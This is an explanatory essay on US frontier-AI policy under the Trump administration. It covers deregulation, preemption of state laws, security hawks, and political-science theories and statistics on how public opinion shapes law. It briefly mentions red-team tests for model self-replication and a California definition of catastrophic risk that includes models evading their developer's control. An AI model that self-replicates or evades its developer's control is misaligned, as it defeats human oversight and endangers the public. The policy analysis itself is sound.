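# Public Concern, Security Hawks and the Deregulatory Stance on Frontier AI in the United States

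## The deregulatory stance and the two forces pressing on it

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since January 2025, President Donald Trump's administration has opposed binding federal rules on these models, along with state rules that it calls burdensome. Two forces press on this deregulatory stance. One is public worry about how AI will affect jobs, children and human control over machines. The other is a group of politicians who treat AI as a military and intelligence matter, above all in the rivalry with China.

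Regulating frontier AI requires deciding which models count as frontier models. California's 2025 law on frontier developers, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, uses computing power. It defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. California Assembly staff describe frontier models more simply as the largest and most powerful AI systems. Because a fixed threshold becomes outdated as AI advances, the law also requires the state's technology department to review the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

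### What the administration undid, and what it proposed

The federal rules that Trump inherited were mostly reporting requirements. In an executive order in October 2023, President Joe Biden told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models disclose their training plans, how they protected their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and how their models did in red-team tests, where testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Those tests covered help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and self-replication. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirements applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster of that size, running at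 its theoretical peak, would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. None of these reporting requirements made a company get permission before releasing a model.

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, along with 77 other orders and memoranda, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He cited diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but gave no reasons specific to AI. He gave those three days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He made global AI "dominance" US policy, told officials to suspend, revise or rescind any agency actions under Biden's order that stood in the way of that policy, and asked for an action plan within 180 days.

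Vice President JD Vance took the message to an AI summit in Paris that February. He told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (GZERO Media, 2025). He also said he hoped to hear a "deregulatory flavor" in the conference's conversations (The Hill, *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit*). More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration on responsible AI. The United States and Britain did not (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*).

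The action plan followed in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes it to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The plan, preserved as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It called for agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and to limit that funding where the rules might make it less effective. It also called for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under Biden to check whether any unduly burdened AI.

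In the same document, the three officials conceded that the inner workings of frontier systems are poorly understood, and proposed that the government evaluate frontier models, in partnership with their developers, for risks of cyberattack and of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Their one proposed mandate would require any institution with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, with enforcement in place of voluntary pledges. The administration therefore accepted from early on that advanced AI carries risks, but it resisted placing a binding duty on the companies that build the models.

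The deregulatory stance still allowed for some rules. "We need one common-sense federal standard that supersedes all states," Trump said at the plan's launch, as quoted in Michigan Public's *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race* (2025). Overriding state law through federal law or action is called preemption. Trump pursued it in a December 2025 order against state AI laws and in March 2026 recommendations to Congress. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists both among the administration's main AI policies.

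### The case for a light touch

Defenders of the deregulatory stance worry first about what a bad rule would prevent. In Paris, Vance compared AI to the steam engine and warned that the new industrial revolution would never arrive if overregulation scared innovators away from taking risks. This worry is serious, partly because nobody counts the medicines or companies that a rule kept from existing. Vance added that onerous regulation would unfairly benefit incumbents. The introduction to *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) repeats this line in the annotated edition from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A firm with a large legal department can handle paperwork that would put a rival with ten employees out of business. Sacks, in remarks that PBS reported, also thought trying to stop technology was futile, and compared it to ordering the tides to stop.

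The deregulatory stance also rests on competition with China. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits, which makes delay a security risk. A year later Reynold Schweickhardt pressed the point in *Is Congress Undermining Trump's AI Agenda?* (2026), an opinion article for the conservative Daily Signal. The Chinese start-up Z.ai had just released a model that Schweickhardt judged nearly as powerful as Anthropic's best. If the American lead is that small, a rule that delays American developers by a few months could erase it. The strength of this argument depends on how much delay a rule would cause. Waiting for a licence might well take months, while sending the government test results that a company already holds would take far less time.

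The third reason is the number of different state rules. In his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump objected that 50 different regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some state laws push ideological bias into models. He had also argued at the July 2025 launch that three or four strict states could hold everyone up, as News From The States reported. The argument is that a developer builds one model for the whole country, so the strictest state's rules end up applying everywhere. R Street's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* likewise called for a national framework to protect interstate commerce in AI.

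Whether strict states' rules really bind everyone depends partly on whether developers can technically adjust a system for one state alone or have to change the model for everybody. DWT (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points out that developers can tell fairly well which state a user is in. A duty to filter certain answers might therefore stay local, but a duty to test a model before release cannot, since there is only one model to test.

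The start-up argument also applies to some state laws more than others. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so ten-person firms don't face them. It also lets companies meet its incident-reporting duty through an equivalent federal standard, if the state designates one. These provisions do less to answer the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. Even Anthropic, which builds frontier models and has supported some regulation of them, told the administration that it shared this concern, though it opposed stopping states from acting if the federal government would not.

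### Why a popular rule can lose

Polls on AI policy measure support, the share of people who say they favour a policy when asked. Elections depend more on salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues.

In a hypothetical district of 1,000 voters, 750 favour compulsory safety tests for frontier models and 250 oppose them. Only 20 of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, because the rest decide on prices, immigration or party. Among the opponents, 30 would, perhaps because they work for companies whose costs the tests would raise. A representative who backs the tests would therefore gain 20 votes and lose 30, despite 75% support in the polls. If the number of supporters who would change their vote rose to 60, the representative would come out 30 votes ahead, even though the poll result would be the same.

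A change in salience can therefore move a politician even when public support stays the same. A focusing event, which is a sudden and visible harm such as an accident or attack, can cause such a change by putting an issue on the agenda. When salience is low and few people base their vote on an issue, politicians have more room to follow donors, party leaders or their own convictions, which for some concern national security.

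### The security hawks

A security hawk is a politician or official who gives more weight to military and intelligence risks, today mainly from China, than to commercial interests. In Congress in 2025, the Republican hawks included Senators Tom Cotton and Jim Banks and Representative John Moolenaar, who chaired the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The Democratic hawks included Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on that committee. Security hawks' preferred tool is the export control, a rule requiring a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. For AI, the controlled goods are mostly advanced chips and the machines that make them.

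Security hawks are awkward opponents for the administration because they share its goal of winning the AI race with China, which is one of its reasons for deregulating. The action plan also includes several measures hawks want, such as checks on where exported chips end up, new controls on parts for chipmaking equipment, and closer work with intelligence agencies on smuggling. The disagreement is over selling American AI technology abroad. Janet Egan of CNAS noted that Trump had scrapped Biden's worldwide framework for limiting chip exports and announced large AI deals with Gulf states, a shift from restricting the technology towards promoting it abroad. A hawk may agree with Trump about winning the race and still think that chips sold abroad help China catch up.

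Security hawks share some goals with worried voters but not others. Denying chips to China does not help a parent alarmed by what a chatbot tells a child, or an office worker who expects to lose a job to software. A hawk who wants American companies to move faster may even be asking for what that worker fears. Voters who fear loss of control have more in common with hawks, because both can want dangerous models tested before release and their weights protected from theft. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes concerns of both groups. It covers models that give expert help with weapons, carry out cyberattacks without human oversight, or evade their developer's control, where a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

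Even there the two groups may want different things from a test. Hawks can accept classified results that only agencies see, but members of the public who distrust the companies probably want the results published. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes an apparent federal shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack. That shift serves the hawks better than it serves most worried voters.

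### Making law against a president's wishes

A bill ordinarily needs a majority in the House of Representatives, a majority in the Senate and the president's signature to become law. Committee chairs and party leaders control which bills reach the floor, and they are usually reluctant to bring up bills that would embarrass a president of their own party. In the Senate, most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and force a final vote.

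If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can override the veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If everyone votes, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 34 senators are enough to sustain a veto. (Political scientists use the term "veto pivot" for the member whose vote decides whether an override reaches two-thirds.) Republicans held 53 Senate seats when the Congress elected in 2024 first met, so a united Democratic side needed 13 Republicans to end debate and 20 to override a veto.

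Members of Congress can make a measure harder to veto by attaching it to a must-pass bill, one that Congress passes every year or cannot let lapse. A president who would veto the measure alone then has to decide whether stopping it is worth losing the whole package. For technology measures, the most common vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. But leaders negotiate the final text largely in private, and they can drop an attached measure without a recorded vote against it.

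Opponents of regulation can use big bills too. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz championed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's large tax and spending bill. Special budget rules let that bill pass the Senate without the 60 votes most bills need, so the moratorium had about the easiest route available. Republicans still removed the moratorium before the final vote, after many Republican governors had objected.

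### Three ways for the stance to give way

The moratorium's defeat is an example of blocking, where Congress or the states stop a deregulatory measure. Blocking is the easiest course for a coalition, since state laws stand if Congress does nothing. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine stressed that Trump's December 2025 order did not preempt any state law. Congress presumably could, but only if it agreed on a national framework. The difficulty of passing legislation in Congress protects AI companies from a federal statute, but it also protects the states from preemption. A block may have little lasting effect, however. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS observed that after Congress dropped the moratorium, the administration turned to federal funding to get a similar effect.

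A second way is an executive shift, in which the president acts against the earlier position. The obvious candidate is Trump's June 2026 order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. CIO Dive called it a striking about-face, while the Congressional Research Service saw a broad continuation of the voluntary approach. Both descriptions are partly right, because the government now wanted an early look at new models but companies could decline.

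The third way is for Congress to pass a binding law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it had passed no AI regulatory legislation as of December 2025. A law is the hardest of the three to get, but also the hardest to undo, because repeal requires the same process as passage. An executive shift can be reversed quickly, as Biden's order was.

Past fights over other technologies and threats can indicate which of these results is likely, provided that the same questions go to each of them:

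- What did the president want? Beating a hostile executive, meaning a president who publicly opposed a measure, threatened to veto it or had officials lobby against it, is much stronger evidence than beating an indifferent one.
- What triggered the fight? A disaster, a slow rise in public concern and a warning from intelligence officials put pressure on different people.
- Who joined the coalition, and did it include members of the president's own party?
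- What vehicle did the coalition use: a bill of its own, an amendment to a must-pass bill, a state law?
- How did the votes fall? A margin above two-thirds can make a president sign a bill that he dislikes, without any veto to record the defeat.
- Did the result last? Presidents can water down a law through waivers or weak enforcement, and a later Congress can repeal it.

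## Theories of how attention and threat change policy

A policy that suits a well-organised industry can survive for decades, even when polls show that most people oppose it, and then collapse within a few years. Political scientists have tried to explain this pattern for about seventy years, and the deregulatory stance raises the same question again. Some theories attribute the collapse to public attention and others to a perceived threat. Both have to account for the voting rules of Congress, which can keep a law in place even after most members have turned against it.

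### Widening the conflict

In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, the American political scientist Schattschneider (1957) argued that the size of a conflict does much to determine who wins it. For example, if a company is getting its way while settling a rule with an agency, it wants to keep the discussion small. The people losing out look for allies outside, such as a newspaper, a committee chair and eventually voters. Every newcomer changes the balance of forces, and the original winner may end up in the minority. Schattschneider called keeping a conflict small "privatization" and enlarging it "socialization".

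If he was right, AI developers should do best while only engineers, lobbyists and officials are discussing the rules, and worse once parents, unions and state legislators join in. But he did not claim that newcomers always join the losing side. A thousand small software firms worried about compliance costs would also enlarge the fight, and they would probably side with the developers.

Schattschneider also thought that a bigger, unrelated conflict was more dangerous to a cause than its direct opponents were. Public attention and loyalty are limited, so intense conflicts displace weaker ones, and he suspected that nationalism was the strongest divisive force in the modern world. A campaign about chatbots and children could therefore fail without anyone arguing against it, because a confrontation with China had taken over the news.

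He offered this as a way of looking at politics and admitted that nobody could prove it. It would look doubtful, though, if technology disputes repeatedly drew in many new participants and still ended the way the insiders had wanted.

### The issue-attention cycle

Even if the public joins a fight, it may not stay involved. In *Up and down with ecology*, the economist Downs (1972) described a cycle that he saw in most important domestic issues in the United States. For years, only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which also comes to believe that a solution is near. People gradually learn what the solution would cost, and that the arrangements behind the problem benefit some people, often millions. Some get discouraged, some avoid the subject and others get bored, while a new issue competes for their attention. After that, interest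 revives only now and then, but the agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually survive.

Downs expected this pattern mainly for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting enough to hold public attention. Harm to children from chatbots may fit, since most families don't experience it and many people like chatbots. Mass unemployment among office workers would not fit, because it would continue to affect too many voters month after month.

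*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested whether government activity rises and falls in this way. It counted 2,071 times between 1933 and 1982 that the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and compared these with 79 Gallup polls asking Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, this activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four more it peaked in the following decade. If the peaks had fallen at random across the five decades, only about four areas would have fitted either pattern. In the five areas where the paper compared the years before and after the peak decade, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards.

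This supports Downs's claim that a burst of attention creates institutions that remain after it fades. It is weaker evidence that attention caused the activity, because a war or an energy crisis can produce both, and decade-long intervals track the public mood only roughly. It is also easier to create a new office than to impose a binding rule on an industry.

In Downs's cycle, timing is crucial for supporters of a measure the president opposes, because the president may only need to stall until the public loses interest. In the thermostatic model, demand instead falls because government has supplied some of what people wanted. Downs's cycle would not fit AI if public concern stayed high for years after the costs of acting became clear, without new shocks to renew it.

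### Policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon tried to explain why some alarms lead to action before they fade. He interviewed more than 240 participants in federal policymaking, mostly in health and transport, according to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*. Kingdon adapted his theory from research on how universities and other complex organisations make decisions.

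DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe three separate streams of activity. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something government should fix, often after an accident or a worrying statistic. In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals and spend years making them acceptable. The politics stream consists of the public mood, elections and changes of personnel. Occasionally all three line up and open a policy window, a short period in which action is possible. A policy entrepreneur, someone willing to put time and reputation into a proposal, has to connect the ready-made solution to the problem before the window closes.

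In Kingdon's account, people who already have a draft bill have the advantage when a policy window opens. If an AI system helped to cause a serious cyberattack tomorrow, Congress would probably turn to existing proposals, even ones that had little to do with the attack. The account would be weakened if major laws passed after disasters often had not been proposed beforehand, or if well-prepared proposals were no more likely to pass after a disaster than before it. A fair test requires an analyst to identify the window before a law passes, because anyone can say afterwards that one must have been open.

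An issue can also reach the agenda without producing a law. A president can appoint a task force and give speeches about AI risk, for example, and still veto a bill to address it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes agenda setting, in which ideas compete, from adoption, in which government formally selects one as policy.

### Policy image and venue

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones wanted to know how powerful industries lose protection they have had for decades. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the proposal for what became an influential book, followed eight issues through the twentieth century, including pesticides, smoking and car safety.

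In their account, enthusiasm for a new technology lets an industry and friendly officials build institutions that suit them. The arrangement depends on a policy image, which is how people understand the issue, and a venue, which is an institution with authority over it. While the image is positive and the venue is friendly, outsiders have little reason or opportunity to interfere. Critics then spread a more negative image and look for a court, a committee or a state government that will listen. Hearings in the new venue bring bad publicity, which damages the image further and draws in more institutions. Policy that had changed slowly for decades can then change very fast. This explanation became known as punctuated equilibrium theory, and *Essays on Policy Dynamics* stresses that the same institutions produce both the small adjustments and the sudden large changes.

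Civilian nuclear power was a central example. In 1955 Americans expected reactors to make electricity "too cheap to meter". The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry, and a single joint committee of Congress oversaw the commission. In the 1960s and early 1970s, scientists and environmental groups began to contest reactor licences and went to court, and a 1971 ruling forced the commission to take environmental effects more seriously. Congress split the commission in 1974 to separate regulation from promotion, and dissolved the joint committee in 1977. The famous focusing event, the Three Mile Island accident, came in 1979, after the industry had lost most of its political protection and utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors.

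Baumgartner and Jones's *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (1991) uses the term "subsystem collapse" for changes like these, which let groups unfriendly to an industry take part in making policy for it. But slower growth in electricity demand and rising construction costs also hurt nuclear power, so changes in image and venue do not fully explain its decline. A working paper on British nuclear power, *Nuclear Energy* (2006), found some support for the theory but also weaknesses. Because nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco are all industries that lost ground, they show more about how a collapse happens than about how often collapses occur.

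The White House is a friendly venue for frontier AI, but the states were never part of that arrangement. Baumgartner and Jones would therefore see preemption as an attempt to close rival venues before AI's image worsens. Their theory would be in doubt if AI's image did worsen and states and courts took up the issue for many years, yet the rules for developers stayed the same.

### Quiet politics

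The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers of large firms got the rules they preferred in all four countries, often against strong political opposition. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2010) explains this by arguing that business power goes down as salience goes up.

When few voters are watching, politicians and reporters defer to managers' expertise, and managers get seats on the informal committees that write the rules. Once voters care, politicians can gain by opposing business, and reporters have a reason to learn the technical details. A review of Culpepper's book *Quiet politics* (2011) describes a Dutch case in which voters were not paying attention. In 1997 a committee chaired by a former chief executive, with no union members, wrote forty recommendations for a voluntary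 code of corporate governance. Companies essentially ignored them, so the code failed as regulation, but it left the companies' defences against hostile takeovers intact, which was what managers wanted most. A voluntary scheme for frontier AI could similarly give politicians something to point to instead of a law.

American evidence also supports Culpepper's view. American Affairs reports that Mark Smith examined more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. However, issues that unite all of business are often already salient, so Smith's finding may not apply to a technical rule that affects five AI companies.

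Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, tested how voters react to a corporate scandal. They showed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States news coverage of the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. In all four countries, the coverage increased support for regulating technology companies and made the issue more important to people, partly by making them angry. A disaster may have less effect without a scandal. According to Prospect's review of a book by Culpepper and Lee, they found that the 2008 financial crisis was not enough on its own to produce strong regulation. A scandal can embarrass lobbyists' allies in the legislature into standing aside for a while.

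Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, later raised two doubts. Salience gives voters leverage only if they see the same news, and partisan outlets increasingly cover different stories. Governments also depend on particular firms for growth. Ireland built its economy around American technology companies, and successive governments looked after them through decades of political turmoil. An administration that counts on AI investment might likewise protect developers even when the dispute draws heavy public attention. Culpepper's main claim would be wrong if business won as often on issues voters care about as on issues they ignore.

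### Turning an issue into a matter of survival

Security hawks may not need angry voters at all. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, in *Security* (1998), described how officials can lift an issue out of ordinary politics, a process they called securitization. In their account an issue becomes a security issue through persuasion, whatever the real size of the danger:

1. Someone with authority, such as a minister or a general, names something that must survive, such as a state, a people or an economy.
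2. The speaker describes a threat to its existence, and a point after which it will be too late to act.
3. The speaker argues that ordinary procedure is too slow, and asks for exceptional measures such as secrecy, emergency spending or limits on rights.
4. The audience accepts or rejects the argument. Without acceptance, there has only been an attempt at securitization.

Persuasion is easier if the speaker has high standing and the threat resembles something people already fear, such as tanks near a border. If persuasion succeeds, policy should move faster and further than ordinary bargaining allows. The executive is also likely to gain power, because it controls the military, the intelligence agencies and classified information. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde distrusted securitization partly for this reason, and generally preferred to return issues to normal politics. If a coalition faces a hostile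 executive, its warnings may give new powers to a president who does not want to use them on AI developers.

The remedy for a security threat depends largely on what the speaker says is threatened. Control over models is the natural remedy if the threat is to American cities from a pathogen designed with AI. But a speaker worried about the American lead over China may favour fewer rules and more data centres, as the administration argued in its 2025 action plan, and a security hawk can hold both views at once.

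The theory would be less plausible if officials convinced Congress and the president that AI threatened national survival, yet policy still moved through the usual channels at the usual speed. Conviction is hard to measure, however, because politicians can repeat a warning they do not believe, and a warning may persuade senators but not the president.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Members of a coalition can want the same rule for different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. He recalled that when he had reviewed regulations as a government economist, he was surprised that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in removing costly ones.

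Yandle's model was the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for it on moral grounds, and bootleggers want it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supply a reason that politicians can give in public, the bootleggers supply resources, and the two groups never have to meet. Regulators get a simple rule that is easy to administer. Yandle would therefore expect regulation to do best where the same rule serves both a public cause and private gain, and he would expect its details to suit those who profit.

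On chip exports, hawks are the Baptists who make the public case for limits, and the bootleggers could be American AI developers, who might profit if Chinese rivals had fewer chips. On compulsory testing, the bootleggers could be the incumbents that Vance warned about in Paris. Hawks and worried voters are a more unusual pairing because both are Baptists, each with a moral argument but little money.

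In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his own theory crude. His 1983 article leaves out voters, as Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out, although they may be the people the Baptists most need to persuade. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by an economist who had served in several administrations, found that the moral arguments that win can differ dramatically from one administration to the next. Under Trump, a rule that could not pass on safety arguments might pass on warnings about China. Yandle's theory would be much weaker if strict rules often passed when no organised group stood to gain.

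### The pivot model

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) specifies which members of Congress have to change their minds, which none of these authors does. Krehbiel put policies and politicians on a single line and assumed that members back a bill only if it lies nearer to their own preferred point than the status quo does. The result then depends on a few people: the president, the median member (who has half the chamber on either side), the veto pivot (whose vote decides whether a veto is overridden), and the senator whose vote completes the 60 needed to end debate.

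The following numbers are only illustrative. Let 0 stand for no regulation of frontier AI and 100 for the strictest regulation anyone proposes. The status quo is 10, the president prefers 15, the veto pivot 18 and the median member 55. The president will sign bills up to 20, because 20 is as far above 15 as the status quo is below it. By the same reasoning, the veto pivot will back bills up to 26:

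2 × 18 − 10 = 26

Every member who wants stricter regulation than the veto pivot will also vote for those bills, giving them the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Congress can therefore move policy as far as 26 without the president's consent, although its median member prefers 55.

A series of AI accidents now alarms the public. If the alarm moves the veto pivot from 18 to 30, the limit rises from 26 to 2 × 30 − 10 = 50. But if it reaches only members who already wanted strict rules, the median might move from 55 to 80 while the veto pivot stays at 18. The limit then stays at 26, because those members would have voted yes anyway.

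| What happens | Status quo | Veto pivot | Median | Limit for an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 18 | 55 | 26 |
| Only the median moves | 10 | 18 | 80 | 26 |
| The veto pivot moves | 10 | 30 | 55 | 50 |
| The president issues a modest order | 15 | 18 | 55 | 21 |

The order in the last row moves policy from 10 to 15, the president's own preferred point. That is close enough to the veto pivot's preferred point, 18, that the pivot will back nothing above 21. A small executive shift can therefore prevent a stronger statute, provided that the members in the middle expect the order to last. A sincere change in the president's position would instead make a stronger statute easier to pass. If he moved to 40 while the status quo was still 10, Congress would need only 60 votes in the Senate rather than an override. If the senator who completes the 60 preferred 25, Congress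 could move policy as high as 40.

Krehbiel's model leaves out party leaders' control of the floor. It also places policies on a single line, so it can't account for the bargains that must-pass bills allow. If a president repeatedly signed binding AI laws he disliked, even though well under two-thirds of members of Congress supported them, that would be strong evidence against the model.

### Where the theories disagree

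Schattschneider thought that slow procedures and divided powers help to widen a conflict, because each delay gives campaigners another chance to recruit. Downs, by contrast, would expect the public to lose interest in the meantime. A stalled AI bill would support Schattschneider's view if it gained support from new groups each year, and Downs's if its sponsors left for other causes.

Culpepper and Krehbiel differ over whether national salience is enough to change policy. None of the four countries in Culpepper's book has a president with an American-style veto, so an issue that draws enough public attention to defeat business there might still fail in Washington. Krehbiel would expect no new law if the concern came mostly from districts whose representatives already favour regulation. Culpepper's account would fit better if a president opposed to regulation gave in to public pressure before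 the members of Congress whose votes would decide a veto override had changed their positions.

Security arguments are harder to place because they can change the line on which a senator judges a bill. A senator who stands at 12 on regulating business may stand at 60 on keeping dangerous technology from China. Presenting a rule as a security measure can win that senator's vote even when no amount of worry about chatbots would. But security arguments can also reduce support for regulation. If fear of losing the race moves the veto pivot in the example from 18 to 12, Congress can override a veto only for bills up to 14, so the most it can get is the 20 that the president would sign.

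Even after a security law passes, the president may be able to weaken it, since such laws often let the president grant licences and exceptions. A broad coalition could pass an apparently strict rule on frontier models, only for a president who opposes it to waive it. That outcome would fit the fears of Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde. A security law that passed by a wide margin and limited the president's discretion would be evidence against those fears.

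## Statistical studies of whether laws follow public opinion

The theories of attention and threat rest largely on a few industries and crises, so it is hard to tell from them how often the public gets its way on an ordinary issue. For decades political scientists have matched poll questions to later policy, sometimes for more than a thousand proposals at once. They generally find that popular proposals are adopted more often than unpopular ones, but that even a very popular one has less than an even chance of becoming federal policy within a few years.

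Statistical studies measure the link between public opinion and law in two ways. Congruence is how often policy matches what a majority wants, while responsiveness is how much a policy's chances of passing improve as support for it rises. Suppose ten states consider mandatory safety tests for frontier models, with support ranging from 55% to 82%. If only the five states with the most support pass the law, policy is very responsive but matches the majority's wishes in only half the states. If all ten pass it, congruence is perfect but responsiveness is zero, because extra support made no difference. The economist Matsusaka (2024) stresses that the two have no logical connection. A researcher can therefore find that policy responds to public opinion in a country where most popular proposals fail.

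### When opinion changes

*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) compared changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 with changes in policy. The two often moved in the same direction, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) reports that studies of this kind usually find a match about two-thirds of the time. Page and Shapiro thought that opinion was often a proximate cause of policy, and that it affected policy more than policy affected opinion. But they warned against concluding that responsiveness pervades American politics.

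However, large changes in opinion are uncommon. In a later, expanded version of their data, opinion moved by less than six percentage points on 58% of the 1,128 questions that pollsters had repeated. A steady 75% in favour of safety tests would not count as a change, so this research provides little evidence about whether such a majority would get the law it wants.

Alan Monroe studied whether policy changes when the public wants it to. Gilens (2012), in *Affluence and influence*, reports that Monroe found only modest consistency between public preferences and policy in the 1960s and 1970s, and less in the 1980s and 1990s. Consistency was higher on issues that people considered important.

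In 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein coded the results of published studies to see whether they agreed. He concluded that opinion has a substantial effect on policy and that salience increases it. The effect remained strong when researchers took interest groups, parties and elites into account, and it had not changed significantly over time. But Burstein doubted how far the findings generalise, and in Faculti's *The Influence of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2022) he suggested that these studies cover a small and unrepresentative sample of the issues policymakers address.

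This is partly because pollsters ask about issues that are already in the news. Hardly anyone polls the public on a tax clause that helps one company, or on how much computing power should make a model count as a frontier model. The studies therefore probably exaggerate the public's influence over policy as a whole, and especially over technical details.

Salience also affects what Congress discusses more reliably than what it passes. *Who Leads?* describes earlier work by Baumgartner and Jones, which found that public concern about the economy, health, the environment and foreign trade closely tracked the share of congressional hearings on each. A hearing needs only a willing committee chair, so a rise in hearings on AI would be weak evidence that a law was coming.

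### Laws in the states

Researchers can compare how the fifty states handle the same issue. In 2012 Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated each state's support for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education. States were much more likely to have a policy if more of their residents supported it, but policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. On salient issues, policy followed public support more closely and matched the majority's view more often.

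Matching majority opinion half the time is a poor result on yes-or-no questions, because random choices would do as well. Matsusaka, in *Popular Control of Public Policy* (2010), found a slightly better rate of 59% on ten high-profile issues. *Democratic Deficit on Salient Issues*, a 2018 follow-up to Lax and Phillips, found some improvement between 2008 and 2014 on seven health and immigration policies. States were more likely to change policy to fit majority opinion when the majority was larger.

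Individual legislators seem to follow public opinion more often than the governments they belong to. Matsusaka (2025) examined 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws and found that they sided with the majority in their district 66% of the time. The gap between this figure and the half found for governments in the other studies is only suggestive, because the studies cover different issues. But it is about what one would expect if some popular bills die in committee, fail in the other chamber or are vetoed by the governor.

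According to MIT News, Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw found that state policy followed public opinion mainly because governments adapted to it, and only a little because one party replaced another. If AI policy works the same way, governors and legislators who now oppose regulation might come to accept it while still in office.

### The bias toward the status quo

The best-known federal study is Gilens and Page's. They took 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy, and checked whether the change happened within four years. When about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened about 43% of the time. The first two rows below use counts from Bashir's (2015) reanalysis of the data.

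| Proposed change | Adopted within four years |
|---|---|
| All proposals | 33% |
| Neither middle-income nor affluent people favour it | 23% |
| A narrow majority of the public favours it | about 30% |
| About 80% of the public favours it | about 43% |
| Affluent people and interest groups both strongly favour it | about 56% |

Gilens and Page attribute the low rates to a bias toward the status quo created by the American system's separate branches, two chambers and congressional rules. Interest groups add to the bias. At least one of the groups they tracked took a position on 1,357 proposals. Most of the groups involved opposed the change in 55% of these cases and favoured it in 36%.

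Proposed changes that neither income group wanted failed 77% of the time, compared with 67% of all proposals, so public opposition may have added only about ten percentage points to the failure rate. A coalition defending state AI laws against preemption would therefore get most of its advantage from the difficulty of passing any proposal.

The 43% is probably also too high for a law that the president opposes, because the sample includes many changes that presidents wanted. The figure also covers four years, the length of a presidential term.

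### Whose opinion counts

Gilens and Page became famous for a different result. They estimated the views of people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, where a household earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, and built an index of whether powerful interest groups supported or opposed each proposed policy change. They then used a statistical method called regression to estimate the effect of each group's views while holding the others' constant.

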